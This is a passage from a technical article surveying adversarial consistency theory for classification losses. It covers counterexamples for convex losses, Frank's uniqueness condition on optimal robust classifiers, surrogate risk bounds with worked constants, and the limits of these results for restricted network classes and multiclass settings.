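Any line leaves half of the circle within the adversary's reach, so the risk is at least 50%. The best line reaches 50% by placing the whole noisy quarter in that half, where points count as errors whatever their labels. Minimising any of four standard losses gave a line about 37 degrees away from the best one, with a risk of about 52.6%. The ramp and sigmoid losses, which are calibrated here, did no better than the uncalibrated hinge loss and cross-entropy. Bao and colleagues' experiment had seemed to confirm consistency because of a mistake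 in calculating the lowest adversarial risk.

The 2021 paper proves that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent for linear classifiers in the adversarial setting. Its abstract overstates this negative result by omitting the restriction to linear classifiers. If the classifier may be any function, the ρ-margin loss is a continuous surrogate that is consistent.

Meunier and colleagues then objected to the strict rule that both papers used for ties. If all the data sit at one point and the two labels are equally likely, a score of zero minimises every convex loss. The strict rule counts that score as wrong for both labels, so its risk is 1, although ½ is attainable. No convex loss would then be consistent even without an adversary, which contradicts the 2006 result.

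The objection is correct for the ordinary setting but does not change the main conclusions about the adversarial setting. The sequence on the ball never uses a score of exactly zero, so convex losses fail under either rule. The bound for the ρ-margin loss still holds because that loss is already 1 at a score of zero for both labels.

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent and proposed as candidates a family of shifted losses, including the shifted sigmoid. They could show only that these losses are calibrated. The 2023 theorem confirmed that they are also consistent.

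Frank and Niles-Weed claimed in a 2022 preprint that any loss with ordinary consistency is also adversarially consistent, as long as the data have a probability density. Their later counterexample refutes this, because it uses the uniform distribution on a ball, which has a density. The preprint's argument compared exact minimisers, so it did not account for the failing sequence.

### When convex losses work after all

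*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that whether convex losses fail on a given data distribution depends on the optimal robust classifiers, meaning those with the lowest possible adversarial risk.

Several classifiers can tie for the lowest risk, and often the tie is harmless. For example, two of them may differ only on inputs too far from any data for the adversary to reach. Relabelling those inputs in any way then leaves the classifier optimal. Frank treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree with each other is also optimal. If all the optimal classifiers are equivalent, the optimal robust classifier is "unique up to degeneracy".

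For data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is adversarially consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique in this way. On the ball, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere are both optimal, with a risk of ½, but a classifier that mixes their predictions can have a risk of 1. The two optimal classifiers are therefore not equivalent, so the hinge loss is not adversarially consistent in this example.

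In a more natural example, two equally common classes follow bell curves with the same spread and with means at −1 and 1. If ε is below 1, the optimal robust classifier is unique and splits the line at 0, so minimising the hinge loss or the cross-entropy also minimises adversarial risk. If ε is 1 or more, both constant classifiers are optimal. With a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 1.5, for instance, either constant classifier gives a risk of 50%, while splitting at 0 would give 69%. Minimising a convex loss then no longer guarantees minimal adversarial risk. If the classes instead have the same mean but different spreads, the optimal robust classifier is unique for every ε.

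By an equivalent test, the optimal classifier is unique if, for some best attack, an altered input has zero probability of landing where both classes are equally likely. When ε is below 1, the best attack slides the two bell curves towards each other, and the classes are equally likely only at 0. At ε = 1 the curves coincide, so the classes are equally likely everywhere.

Convex losses can therefore fail on data that isn't pure noise, but in this example they start to fail only when the adversary is strong enough to make the inputs useless. That is some reassurance about ordinary adversarial training but not a guarantee, because Frank also cites a distribution whose optimal ordinary classifier is unique but whose optimal robust classifier is not, however small ε is. There is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension, so nobody can verify it for photographs.

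No such check is needed if the two classes are more than 2ε apart, because some classifier then has zero adversarial risk and every loss with ordinary consistency is also adversarially consistent. It is uncertain whether image data meet this condition at the usual values of ε. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people misread some of the altered CIFAR-10 images, which is weak evidence that the condition fails at ε = 8/255.

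### How quickly the risk falls

Consistency describes a limit, while real training stops at some distance from the minimum. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank bounds the remaining adversarial risk. Suppose that under some best attack on the surrogate, the probability of the label +1 is always at least a away from ½. This is Massart's noise condition, applied to the altered data. Then

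R − R_min ≤ K (S − S_min), with K = 2.62 / (φ(0) − C*(½ − a))

provided the denominator is positive. The number 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2, which comes from balancing two cases in the proof. An adversarially consistent loss can use a = 0, so its bound holds on all data. A convex loss needs a above zero, and K grows without limit as a shrinks.

| Loss | Data | K | Largest excess adversarial risk if S − S_min = 0.01 |
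|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | Any | 5.2 | 5.2 points |
| Shifted sigmoid, shift 1 | Any | 11.3 | 11.3 points |
| Hinge | a = ¼ | 5.2 | 5.2 points |
| Cross-entropy | a = ¼ | 20.0 | 20.0 points |

Frank gives an example with a = ¼. The inputs are distributed uniformly over two intervals of equal length, separated by a gap of at least 2ε. The label is +1 with probability ¾ on the right interval and ¼ on the left. Splitting the line in the middle of the gap gives the lowest adversarial risk, 25%. The lowest hinge surrogate risk is 0.50, and if training reaches 0.51, the adversarial risk is at most 30.2%.

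When R_min is zero, the bound becomes R ≤ S/φ(0), which is S/ln 2 for the cross-entropy. This inequality holds on all data, but it is most useful here because S_min is also zero, so a good enough classifier can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

Frank also proves a bound for convex losses that holds whenever the optimal robust classifier is unique, even if Massart's condition fails. The bound depends on how much of the altered data has nearly balanced labels, and it can be extremely loose. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1.4 apart, with ε = 0.2, a hinge surrogate risk within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees only that the adversarial risk is within 29 percentage points of its own minimum. The true excess is probably far smaller, since Frank describes one of the large constants as an artefact of the proof.

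The general constant is also far from the best possible for at least one loss, because the direct bound for the ρ-margin loss has K = 1, not 5.2. Frank left open whether the bounds are optimal, and nobody seems to have settled this by December 2026. The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives sharp rates for a different quantity, the lowest adversarial risk that any method can guarantee from n examples. The method that achieves these rates fits local polynomials and does not minimise a surrogate adversarial risk.

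Using any of these bounds requires knowing S_min, which training does not provide. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to calculate it for a finite set of examples by solving a convex optimisation problem. The method works for cross-entropy and any number of classes. However, the result is the minimum for those examples, not for the distribution they came from.

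### Real networks and more than two classes

The positive theorems let the classifier be any function, but a network of fixed design can compute only some functions, so the guarantee for separated classes can fail. In another experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, a straight line through the origin could separate two classes with an adversarial risk of zero. Minimising the hinge loss over such lines gave an adversarial risk of 7.8%, and minimising the cross-entropy gave 7.6%. The weights had a fixed length, so the scores could not grow large enough to bring either loss to zero. Minimising a ρ-margin loss with a suitable ρ brought both that loss and the adversarial risk to zero.

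*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops bounds for restricted classes of functions. It shows that no useful bound of this kind exists for the worst-case versions of convex losses or the sigmoid, under mild assumptions that most common model classes meet. It does give bounds for the worst-case ρ-margin loss, and these cover linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer.

This is compatible with the theorem that no continuous loss is consistent for linear classifiers, because bounds of this type include an extra term. The term is the gap between the lowest risk any single member of the class can achieve and the risk achievable by choosing the best member separately for each input. When that gap is large, the bound does not guarantee that minimising the surrogate also minimises the adversarial risk.

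The cross-entropy also fails with more than two classes. If only two of the classes ever occur, a network can make the other logits very low and reproduce the sequence on the ball. It is harder to say which losses succeed. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* includes adversarial bounds for several families of multi-class losses, but there appears to be no counterpart of the simple condition C*(½) < φ(0). García Trillos and García Trillos note that a result about unique solutions would need a more general notion of uniqueness, like the one already available for two classes.

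All of these results also assume an exact inner maximisation, so even a consistent loss guarantees nothing when the training attack is weak.

Inconsistent losses are unlikely to be the main reason that robust accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy, although Awasthi and colleagues suggest they may explain it. The CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues cite was robust on nearly all of its training images but on fewer than half of its test images. If the attack on the training images was reasonably strong, a different loss could have removed only the few errors remaining on those images. Most of the shortfall is the gap between training and test performance, which consistency does not address.
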